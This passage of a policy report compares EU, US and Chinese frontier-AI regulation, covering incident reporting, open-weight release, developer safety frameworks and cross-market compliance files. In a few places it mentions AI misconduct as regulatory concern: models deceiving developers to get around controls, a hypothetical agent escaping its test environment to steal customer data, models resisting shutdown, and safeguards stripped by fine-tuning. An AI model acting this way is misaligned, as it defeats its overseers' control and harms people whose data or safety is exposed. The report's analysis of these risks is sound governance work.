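When developers in California release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model, but a large developer breaks the law if it promised in its framework not to release such a model and does so anyway.

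The Chinese framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a green model with standard measures, while a yellow model needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation. A red model needs extraordinary measures, which can include halting deployment or further development. No authority enforces the framework. China's regulator can keep a service off the market, but its assessment mainly covers content. The EU asks detailed questions about hacking and weapons, but no official has to approve a model before release.

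Some Chinese experts want to close this gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to roll a system back or shut it down. Two Beijing institutions led the writing, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and European safety groups. The report describes much the same sequence as the Code but does not represent any government's position.

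### Reporting incidents

| Where | First report due | What counts as an incident | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| EU Code | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters | AI Office |
| EU Code | 10 days | A death | AI Office |
| EU Code | 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | AI Office |
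| California | 24 hours | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| California | 15 days | Any other critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A critical safety incident, defined almost as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
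| China | 4 hours for most network operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Harm to networks, systems or data that reaches at least the second-lowest of four levels of severity | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's authority and the police |

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

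The Chinese deadlines come from general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. TC260's emergency response guide takes the same approach to generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks.

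How each jurisdiction defines a reportable incident matters more than its deadline. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment, breaks into another company and copies the records of 20,000 customers, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code, the developer would have five days to report this, if the Commission is right that the duties on systemic risk cover models still in testing. California may not require a report unless the agent also deceived the developer. China has the shortest deadline, but a data leak there reaches the reporting level at around a million people, so an incident of this size would probably fall below it unless it caused large losses or other serious disruption.

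After the first report, the Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the signatory has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

These rules mostly don't cover near misses. A developer that stops an AI agent from getting out of its test environment usually has no duty to tell anyone, even though its competitors need to know. The World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

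### When anyone can download the model

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer block an account, repair every copy or withdraw the model. The framework Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 therefore changes the steps that depend on this control.

Tse and colleagues would set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. A closed model with a certain level of hacking ability may be safe enough because its provider blocks most abuse, but an open model with the same ability has no such protection. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people to organisations with resources like the developer's own. These groups can benefit from each other's work, because once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, an ordinary user can download it.

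Testing therefore has to include versions of the model that an attacker could create. Testers retrain the model on harmful examples, edit its parameters and then check what it can do. Safeguards are often easy to remove. In research cited by Tse and colleagues, models that had been made to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge regained it after training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing safeguards also increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

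The most durable safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. In the studies Tse and colleagues cite, models trained this way resisted tampering much better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds through a search tool.

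In the yellow zone, the developer can release the model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then more people gained access, partly through a programming interface. Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses that the model finds, but the developer still loses control of the model once the weights are public.

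Open release also has benefits to weigh against its risks. Hospitals and small companies can run the model on their own machines to look for flaws, and outside researchers can check the developer's claims. Tse and colleagues therefore consider a society's resilience when judging whether a release is acceptable, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one. This is reasonable in principle but hard to apply to open weights, which become available in both societies at the same time.

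The framework offers less help after something goes wrong. If a released model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only ask hosting platforms, companies that use the model and other defenders to limit the damage. Who is responsible for a harmful modified copy is still unsettled.

### One hacking score under each set of rules

Suppose a developer tests its new model on 100 simulated break-ins. The model completes 62 on the first attempt. With better tools and ten attempts at each task, it completes 74. The developer's own framework requires stronger safeguards if a model completes 70 or more.

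The result depends on which number is used. Attackers can try as often as they like, so 74 is the better guide, and the Code's rule on drawing out a model's full abilities also supports using it. Even 62 is not comfortably below the threshold. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the model's true first-attempt success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 71%.

| Rules | What the developer does next | What it cannot know |
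|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Counts 74, adds safeguards, brings in outside evaluators, tests again and reports its decision to the AI Office | Whether the AI Office would accept 70 as the threshold |
| California | Follows its own framework and publishes a summary at release | Whether the state would object if the framework counted only first attempts |
| 2026 federal order, if it takes part | Asks whether the model is covered; if so, can give the government access for up to 30 days | The NSA's threshold, and what follows a worrying result |
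| CAISI, under an agreement | Gives CAISI access and discusses the results | What result CAISI would consider too dangerous |
| Chinese registration | Completes the content assessment, which has no place for this score | Whether officials would ask about hacking anyway |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Works out whether the model, its likely users and its setting cross a yellow or red line | The zone, from the score alone |
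| TC260's grading | Grades each application built on the model | The grade, from the score alone |

A developer that wants to sell in all three markets would do best to act on a score of 74 in all of them. The outside evaluation and the account of the safeguards would be useful in the EU and California, and would also fit the Chinese framework. They would not predict the American government's decision on whether a model is covered, because a classified test may measure something else. The NSA could decide that a model scoring 62 on the developer's own tasks is covered, or that one scoring 90 is not.

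If the developer wants to publish the weights, it also needs a test result for the model with its refusals removed. Suppose that version completes 81 tasks. Tse and colleagues would have the developer compare that result with a threshold below 70. A model that was just over the threshold as a closed service would then be far over the lower one, and the developer should consider at least a staged release.

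### How developers' frameworks differ, and whether developers keep to them

Much depends on the quality of the developers' own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that companies have published. They share a basic structure, in which the company sets capability thresholds and decides in advance how it will respond when a model reaches them.

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. The lowest-scoring areas included numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear conditions for pausing development. These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company might be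 more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

The outcome of the example would also depend on the company's framework. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI's framework had a threshold for hacking, while Anthropic's formal thresholds concerned weapons and AI research. The same result of 74 could therefore trigger a fixed response at OpenAI and a discretionary one at Anthropic. Google DeepMind (2025), in an announcement that it updated in April 2026, describes critical capability levels and, in some areas, a new category of "tracked" levels. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the tracked levels an improvement, but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

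Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 and soon afterwards, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them had published no framework by the end of 2025, including all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.AI). A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek signed the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024 but was missing from the updated version, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

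The problem extends beyond China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company from each market: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, and OpenAI led on risk assessment. Mistral has signed the whole EU Code and xAI its Safety and Security chapter, so signing evidently guarantees little. However, the grades partly reflect openness, so a company that tests well but publishes little would score badly.

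A company can also change the promise. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve the problem by stopping alone. The argument has some merit, since a competitor with weaker safeguards might take the lead. But outsiders can place little reliance on a threshold that the developer may drop when it becomes burdensome. California's law allows such changes if a large developer publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A signatory to the EU Code has less freedom, because it must keep a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, even if it rewrites the rest of its framework.

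## Sorting the differences by their cause

Some differences between the three sets of standards are in wording, and these disappear once a developer knows what each term means. A contract can state which sense of "interpretability" it uses, for example. Other differences are in method. Chinese officials want a fixed sample of answers with a pass mark, while the EU wants a reasoned evaluation, and a developer can produce both. Where rules differ only in strictness, the developer can follow the strictest one everywhere.

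A conflict of aims is harder to resolve, because meeting one government's requirement means failing another's. US federal agencies may buy only models that the government considers ideologically neutral, while a chat service in China has to uphold core socialist values. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a benchmark from a Chinese ministry's think tank that tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. Even with a table matching the two requirements, a developer is unlikely to find one answer about Taiwan that passes both, so it needs two versions of the service.

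Aims can also differ without conflicting. The Chinese assessment checks whether a model produces forbidden content, and the EU's Code of Practice checks whether it helps with weapons, but a model can pass both.

The cause of a difference also affects how long it will last. A difference caused by a late standard can disappear within a year or so, once the standards body finishes it, but one caused by a government's fear of unrest will probably last through several generations of models.

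### The law behind the documents

Much of the variation comes from differences in the law behind each document. The Code follows the AI Act and GB/T 45654 follows China's Interim Measures, while the AI RMF is not tied to any federal duty. Defenders of the Code use this explanation when they say that only the Act is binding.

Two American events help test it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had promoted the AI RMF. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that the framework nevertheless stayed in force and in wide use. It rests on a 2020 statute, which the revocation did not affect. Then California passed its frontier law, and large developers had to publish safety frameworks much like those the Code requires, without American values or industry having to change first. OpenAI now uses one document for both the law and the Code.

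Many developers had promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, so California's law made an existing practice compulsory. This makes the case less clear-cut, but it still fits the explanation, which is about how binding a document is.

It is less helpful on content, since it cannot explain why lawmakers in Brussels wrote about systemic risk while officials in Beijing wrote about core socialist values.

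### Political values

The most common explanation for the differences is that each government writes its values into its rules. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the stories each society tells about its identity and the government's role in technology. Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku, 2026) lists value priorities as the first of three causes, with the EU prioritizing fundamental rights, the United States private innovation, and China a balance of development and security.

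Values change slowly, so policies that depend on them should too. Chinese policy fits this well, since it has followed much the same line since a national plan of 2017. American policy does not. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank paper from a project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, describes three federal policies in under two years:

- In October 2023 President Biden's order emphasised safety, civil rights and workers' rights.
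- In early 2025 President Trump revoked it. Antitrust cases against large technology companies continued, so the government seemed to be relying on competition to do some of the work of regulation.
- In July 2025 the AI Action Plan treated everything from power supply and chips to models and standards as a national asset in a race with China. CERRE thinks this brought federal policy closer to the Chinese model.

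Americans did not acquire new values twice in 21 months. They elected a different president, and he then changed course himself.

Policy differences among U.S. states also weaken this explanation. *The Complexity of U.S. Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Policy* (2026) examines 397 policy texts from 36 states with a topic model, software that groups words into themes by how often they occur together. The texts from Hawaii, Oklahoma and New York were the closest to Chinese regulation, and those from California and Massachusetts also ranked high. Voters in Oklahoma and New York agree on little, so shared values probably don't explain why both states ranked so high. The paper's last revision was in February 2025, before California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws.

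Europe's commitment to rights did not weaken in 2026 either, yet the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The amending law cites delays to the standards. Sun adds that the EU depends on small companies and start-ups, which strict rules could hurt disproportionately. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), although short summaries usually attribute that priority only to the United States.

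A defender of the values explanation could reply that values set the limits within which policy moves. The EU delayed its duties but did not repeal them, and no American administration has made chat services pass a test of political content before launch. This reply is persuasive, but it makes the claim much narrower, because values then explain only the few differences that persist whoever is in power, including those that developers find hardest to reconcile.

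### Who writes the standards

American standards come mostly from industry bodies, European ones from bodies acting at the Commission's request, and Chinese ones from state-led committees. One might expect American standards to be flexible, European ones slow and Chinese ones strict.

Who writes a document affects when a company can use it. For the same EU law, independent experts finished the Code about eight months after their first draft, while CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to adopt their first standard. Part of that difference may come from the documents' different subjects and the additional approvals a harmonised standard needs.

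Who writes a text does not determine how precise it is or which dangers it covers. TC260 wrote both GB/T 45654, which has numerical requirements, and the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has none of comparable precision. GB/T 45654 is more precise because officials use it to decide whether a service may launch, and they need a clear result. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote their risk framework without a government mandate, yet they chose nearly the same four dangers as the EU's experts.

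### The make-up of each industry

Governments might also write rules that suit the companies they have. China's leading developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, and the country's standards focus closely on open models. According to The Straits Times, these developers argue that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify open models and use them for defence.

It is hard to tell which came first. The 2017 plan already favoured open-source development, years before DeepSeek existed. CERRE suggests that Beijing may support open models to spread AI through the economy, or because China has no global AI champions to protect. The United States has such companies, yet its Action Plan also promotes open models. 张锐 (2026) notes in the Yicai article *全球AI治理三大模式急需走向合作与共振* that the plan gives these models geostrategic significance.

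California was among the first places to regulate frontier models, even though many of their developers are based there. The industry had more influence over how strict the law was than over what it covered. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required a kill switch and independently audited assessments, because he feared it would harm innovation. The law that passed a year later mainly requires companies to publish their plans and report incidents.

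The industry cannot explain the federal changes, because the same few companies led it throughout. At most, a new president listened to them more.

### The harms governments fear most

CERRE finds that every jurisdiction it studied has much the same policy objectives, including preventing harm, protecting rights, promoting innovation and defending national security. Governments rank these objectives differently, and their rankings change, so on this view each government tests for what concerns it most.

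The American order of June 2026 is the best evidence for this. It covers only models' hacking ability. Wong and Fedasiuk wrote in May that Washington's light-touch approach might be changing because Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model could exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) on an unprecedented scale. Models had become more capable over the previous few months, while the president, the companies and the voters had stayed the same. This is a single case, and the order also went through political bargaining, but none of the other explanations accounts for the timing as well.

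Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Chinese officials have viewed model safety "first and foremost" as a matter of regime security, and the registration test supports their argument. But TC260 now also warns that models have begun to improve themselves at an accelerating pace, and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee or control. It calls for research on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. These statements suggest that the committee is concerned with more than political content.

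But a fear becomes a requirement only when somebody ties it to a licence, a fine or a contract. TC260 has described loss of control in growing detail since 2025, yet a service can still register in China without a test for it.

### Rivalry over whose standards spread

Wong and Fedasiuk also warn that setting the standards helps a country's own companies keep their advantage in world markets. They fear that the spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models will entrench Chinese standards. 张锐 describes the same contest from the Chinese side, identifying three routes to "rule sovereignty" (规则主权). In this account, the United States relies on its technological lead, the EU on trust in its strict rules, and China on sharing the benefits of AI widely.

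The labelling rules are exact enough to be a fair test of whether rivalry shaped the requirements. If it did, the technical details should clash, since an awkward file format is an easy way to burden foreign companies. But Chinese and Western metadata fit into the same image file. Chinese platforms can break foreign signatures, though that looks more like an oversight than a trade barrier. Rivals who want others to adopt their standards also have a reason to make them easy to adopt.

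Rivalry shows more clearly in what governments refuse to accept from each other. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through international agreements, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The objection about weights is much weaker for models that Chinese companies have already published, but confidentiality still matters for unreleased models and for how any model was trained. Without this access, a foreign inspector has to rely on the developer's statements or on external tests.

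### What the published comparisons measured

Several researchers have tried to measure the differences by comparing the texts themselves. Their results depend heavily on which texts they chose.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) reports the most careful reading, a line-by-line review of eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 policies from AI companies. The researchers recorded every risk that a text named, merged those that meant the same thing and arranged the result in four levels, with 314 specific risks at the bottom. They worked without language models to avoid invented entries. The policies of DeepSeek, the only company in the sample that served all three markets, covered the most categories. More categories are not always better, because, according to the paper, some of those that Chinese rules impose, such as "damaging state interests",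 amount to censorship.

Coding of this kind can identify the risks named in a text, but not how much a regulator cares about each one. The list was also deliberately drawn from government policies with some binding restrictions, leaving out standards that did not list specific risks. It is therefore useful for comparing prohibitions but provides little information about voluntary standards.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, reach the gloomiest conclusion. They argue that the three governments use the same words for different things, so that technical adjustments alone cannot align their rules. Their software moved a window of 15 words through official texts from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which words appeared together. It then scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

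NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. The word closest to "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the closest to 安全 (*anquan*) was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable.

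The American result is fragile because it appears to rest on a single mention of "robustness". A word that occurs once falls into 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" was in exactly 15 in the paper's data. "Safety" was in 280 windows, and 14 windows contained both words. The score is high because chance would put them together in only about two. "Reliability", the second-closest word, has the same problem. "Health" appeared in 975 European windows, so the European result has much more evidence behind it.

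The Chinese result has a different weakness, in that "stability" scored only slightly higher than "evaluation" and "rights and interests" (about 0.23 each). The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which the English analysis counted separately, so part of the apparent difference between governments may come from language.

*No Fate But What We Make* (Schoch, 2026) used related methods and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The dissertation covers 37 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and measures their words separately from the concepts behind them. The vocabularies differed, but the concepts grew more alike, especially on safety, ethical principles and the need for standards. Schoch therefore suggests that coordination may be easier than the wording implies. Measuring conceptual similarity also has a limit, because the software can rate a recommendation to keep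 logs as very similar to a law that punishes companies for not keeping them.

Simple counts are easy to misread. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in Chinese documents. This figure measures how often the documents mention binding legislation, not what share of Chinese rules are binding or whether companies obey them. Du's main texts were also four different kinds of document: the AI Act, an American executive order, a Chinese development plan and the voluntary standards of the engineers' association IEEE.

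The same problem affects Nizza (2025), who compared the AI Act with American executive orders and found many more legal and procedural terms on the European side. A statute would contain more such terms than an executive order even if both governments wanted the same thing. The sources Guo and Zhang give as examples also mix a European law with an American order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative.

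Unlike word counts, case studies can show how rules work in practice. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) draws on policy documents, interviews and case studies in areas such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Its results match the usual description of the EU as structured, the United States as decentralised and China as centralised. But the paper relies on publicly documented cases, and Al-Maamari acknowledges that translation may lose legal and cultural nuances in the Chinese texts.

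*How countries write their AI futures* compares documents of the same kind, scoring the national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes. It finds more variety than three models can describe. But strategies are statements of ambition, and an auditor could not check a company against one.

None of these studies was designed to compare voluntary standards with each other. Comparing a European law with American guidance exaggerates how legalistic Europe is and how relaxed the United States is. It would be fairer to compare the Code, the AI RMF and TC260's framework. They still differ, but under all three a developer should identify risks, test for them, reduce them and keep monitoring after release.

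### The case for convergence

The evidence that the three are converging is stronger than their governments' speeches suggest. Sun finds that all three focus on higher-risk uses and rely on transparency, most visibly through labels on AI-generated content. 张锐 lists five points on which countries broadly agree, including traceability and explainability, risk grading and a ban on algorithmic discrimination. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* argues that the stereotype in its title obscures priorities the United States and Europe share.

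Governments can easily agree on principles and still differ on the rules. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, written before the AI Act was final, found that the two sides agreed on the principles of trustworthy AI but differed on most specifics. Silva, in *Decoding Global AI Governance*, reports that regulations from more than 60 countries align significantly with EU rules. Shared wording does not guarantee the same enforcement, however.

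The concrete overlaps are more convincing. The lists of dangerous capabilities are nearly identical, and TC260's account of models that resist shutdown draws on the same kind of reported tests that worry American and European researchers. The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a common summary of the science. Many of the documents borrow from ISO or refer to it, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* combines ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act in a single taxonomy.

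Even pessimists see some room for the three systems to work together. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) call the three sets of rules "fundamentally incompatible", but propose a single structure that a company can use to manage its duties under all of them. Yang and colleagues, who attribute the differences to national narratives, recommend looking for common ground in narrow technical areas.

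Standards have converged most on dangers that are the same everywhere. Malicious code works the same way in Shanghai and Chicago, so testers in both cities can look for the same thing, but what counts as an insult to the state varies by country. Developers can therefore expect tests for hacking and biological weapons to become more alike, while tests of political content remain different.

### The differences sorted

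A developer can handle the first eight differences below with one model and some extra work. The last three require separate arrangements for different markets. The causes listed are the most likely ones, and several differences have more than one.

| Difference | Kind | Likely cause | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Interpretability" can mean why a system gave an output or how its inner parts work | Wording | Different professional habits | Define the term in each contract |
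| *Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security" | Wording | Language | Check the context before translating |
| China requires an "AIGC" metadata field; the EU marking code wants signed metadata and a watermark | Method | Different authors | Put all of them in the same file |
| TC260 grades each application by its setting, intelligence and scale; the EU starts with the model's training computation and capabilities | Method | The law behind the documents | Keep both assessments |
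| The strictest model rules start at 10^25 operations in the EU; the frontier law starts at 10^26 in California | Strictness | Lawmakers' caution about burdening industry | Prepare from 10^25 |
| China sets a minimum height for labels on images; the EU code sets none | Strictness | A mandatory standard that officials can check | Use the Chinese height wherever a label is needed |
| The AI RMF lets each organisation choose its human oversight; the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems | Strictness | The law behind the documents | Design to the AI Act |
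| China tests content before launch; the EU's Code tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control | Aim, without conflict | Different fears | Run both sets of tests |
| China requires companies to keep some content logs for six months; the EU marking code wants optional output logs deleted once they have served their purpose | Aim | Tracing users against protecting privacy | Set separate deletion dates |
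| China requires core socialist values; US federal buyers require ideological neutrality | Aim | Political values | Offer separate versions |
| The American government's hacking test is classified; EU officials need methods they can examine | Aim | National security and rivalry | Run its own documented tests for the EU |

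## Building one compliance file for three markets

A compliance file holds a company's evidence that it follows the rules, with a table showing which requirement each document or test answers. The developer with one model for three markets can build one file instead of three, in seven steps:

1. List the duties.
2. Choose a base document.
3. Map the other documents onto it.
4. Collect the evidence once.
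5. Add what only one market requires.
6. Have someone else check the file.
7. Keep it current.

For a frontier developer, the EU's Code of Practice is the best base for the file because it requires the evidence that is most expensive to produce. In the worked example below, one piece of evidence is enough for 7 of 17 requirements, another 8 need additions, and 2 conflict. A government can still refuse to let the product in even if the file is complete.

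### Listing the duties

Nannini and colleagues advise providers of agents to begin with what the agent does, rather than its legal category: its actions in the outside world, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The airline's refund agent reads bookings, sends payments and writes to passengers, so in the EU it falls under the GDPR and the AI Act's transparency rules. These rules include a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* mentions. A new use, such as helping to decide who gets travel credit, could make the agent high-risk without any change to its software.

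Each duty then gets its own row, with the text it comes from, the date it takes effect and the consequence of ignoring it. The row should also show whether the developer or the airline owes the duty, because each may assume the other has the evidence.

The list will be long, but engineers are used to working with many standards. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) cites a count of more than 250 technical standards used in a single laptop.

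### Choosing a base document

| Base | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Free, covers every kind of AI, and has about a dozen published crosswalks | The organisation decides how much evidence is enough |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside auditor can certify it | The certificate covers the organisation, not the model |
| Code of Practice | Asks for specific evidence about frontier models | Says little about how customers use the model |

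Schiff calls the AI RMF a process-based standard, meaning it sets out procedures to follow. An outcome-based standard sets a result to reach, as the Chinese content test does with its pass marks. An auditor can check procedures fairly easily, but a company can also follow them superficially. A record that shows only that a developer tested its model does not contain the score that another document requires.

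ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routine checks an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certifier examines whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers a stated scope, such as one company's development of chat services. It does not certify that any model is accurate, safe or legal, and two certified companies could make opposite decisions about the same model.

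The certificate is still useful to a customer who can't inspect a supplier. Singapore has adopted the standard nationally and runs an accreditation programme for it, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

The developer should start from the Code, because redoing an expensive test costs far more than rewriting a policy. If it starts from the AI RMF and records one quick test for hacking ability, it will have to test again for the Code, with better tools and more attempts. If it starts from the Code, it can fill in the AI RMF's rows from work it has already done. It can add ISO/IEC 42001 if customers ask for a certificate. Schiff recommends this kind of layering, with each organisation adopting as much as it has the capacity to apply.

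The airline only uses a model, so it would do better with the AI RMF.

### Mapping the other documents

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks, which are tables that match the AI RMF to other texts. NIST checks that a submitted table reflects the AI RMF accurately, but it does not endorse the other text or promise that either text fully covers the other. The list includes documents from Singapore, Japan and South Korea but none from China, and the only version of the AI Act on it is the early proposal. The developer therefore has to write the two most important crosswalks, to the Code and to China's GB/T 45654, itself.

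The Singaporean tables are a good model. AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. It covers 11 principles and measures systems without giving them a pass or fail. In October 2023 the US and Singaporean governments matched it to the AI RMF. The first row of their table (NIST, 2023) matches one AI RMF category, on having policies for AI risk, to entries under nine AI Verify headings.

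Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* gives the reason for such untidy matches: the AI RMF is for managing risk, and AI Verify is for testing systems. The table also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because the AI RMF has no equivalent testing toolkit. IMDA calls the two frameworks "aligned", which is a fair description of their aims, but a company that follows one still lacks some of the evidence needed for the other.

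A later table, from NIST (2025), matches individual actions in the Generative AI Profile to AI Verify. It matches only one action to AI Verify's heading on human agency and oversight. It matches most of the profile's group of actions on overseeing AI to "accountability", which in AI Verify concerns management during development. Searching both texts for "oversight" would therefore miss most of the matches. But a developer who relied on the table could submit an organisation chart as evidence that people can stop the system, which the chart does not prove.

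Microsoft's crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST hosts, has a similar weakness. It matches the AI RMF's outcome on human oversight processes to ISO clauses on responsible design, technical documentation and information for users. The airline could produce documents for all three and still have nobody on duty who can stop a payment. The crosswalk also mistakenly gives clause B.2.2 two titles, "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and it uses the final draft of the ISO standard instead of the published text.

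Errors grow when a company joins two crosswalks. Suppose the developer maps the AI RMF to AI Verify through ISO/IEC 42001, starting with the outcome that the model has been explained. Microsoft's table links that outcome to ISO clauses on the origin of data, deployment and documentation. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) links those clauses to data governance, transparency and several other headings, but never to explainability. The NIST table links the outcome directly to explainability. The developer should therefore map every document directly to its base.

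### Two meanings of "risk"

The most serious mistake is to match two clauses because both contain the word "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO's general standard on risk, ISO 31000, adds "on objectives", which normally means the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which excludes good effects.

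Suppose the developer sells banks a tool that assesses loan applicants. The Act treats such tools as high-risk. The tool assesses 10,000 people a year and, because of a bias, wrongly refuses 100 of them. The developer expects complaints to cost it €20,000 and the tool to earn it €2 million. Measured against the developer's own objectives, the risk is small and the opportunity large. Under the Act's definition, the risk includes each applicant's 1% chance of losing a loan through bias, and the €2 million does not reduce that chance.

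ISO's standard also requires an assessment of how a system affects individuals and society, so a careful company would already have written down the 100 refusals. But the company largely decides what to do about them. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a paper by the Commission's scientists, finds "fundamental differences" between protecting an organisation's objectives and protecting people. It expects standards for the Act to require tests showing that safeguards for people are effective.

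Europe therefore wrote a separate standard on quality management. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 "are not aligned" with the quality system that the Act requires. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI Office had already indicated this in May 2024.

The October 2025 European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines risk much as the Act does and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. It also defines quality as compliance with the Act, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, includes what customers expect.

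The draft separates two kinds of risk that are easily confused when matching standards. Clause 6.1 covers threats to the quality system, such as a shortage of trained staff. Clause 8.1 covers the product's dangers to people, and a note cautions against confusing the two. Yet an annex matches the draft to ISO/IEC 42001 only by whole chapters, pairing the draft's "Planning" chapter with the ISO chapter of the same name, which includes the company's AI risk assessment. A developer following the annex could file that assessment under "Planning" and believe that it had dealt with the danger to applicants.

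Starting from an ISO certificate, the developer would have to add at least the following for its loan tool:

- a strategy that shows how it meets each legal requirement, for which the annex lists no ISO counterpart
- a process for finding and reducing harm to people's health, safety and rights
- the Act's procedures for monitoring the tool after sale and reporting serious incidents
- documentation for auditors and authorities in an official EU language

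CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* takes the more relaxed view that most organisations "can adapt rather than rebuild". The law firm is right about training records, document control and internal audits, which a certified company can largely keep, but the risk assessment needs new work. The developer should also check the final text, EN 18286:2026, because it may differ from the draft.

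Document names can also mislead. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* describes a draft that would turn the ISO standard into a European one, but the letters "EN" alone would not bring a presumption of conformity.

### Collecting the evidence and counting the overlap

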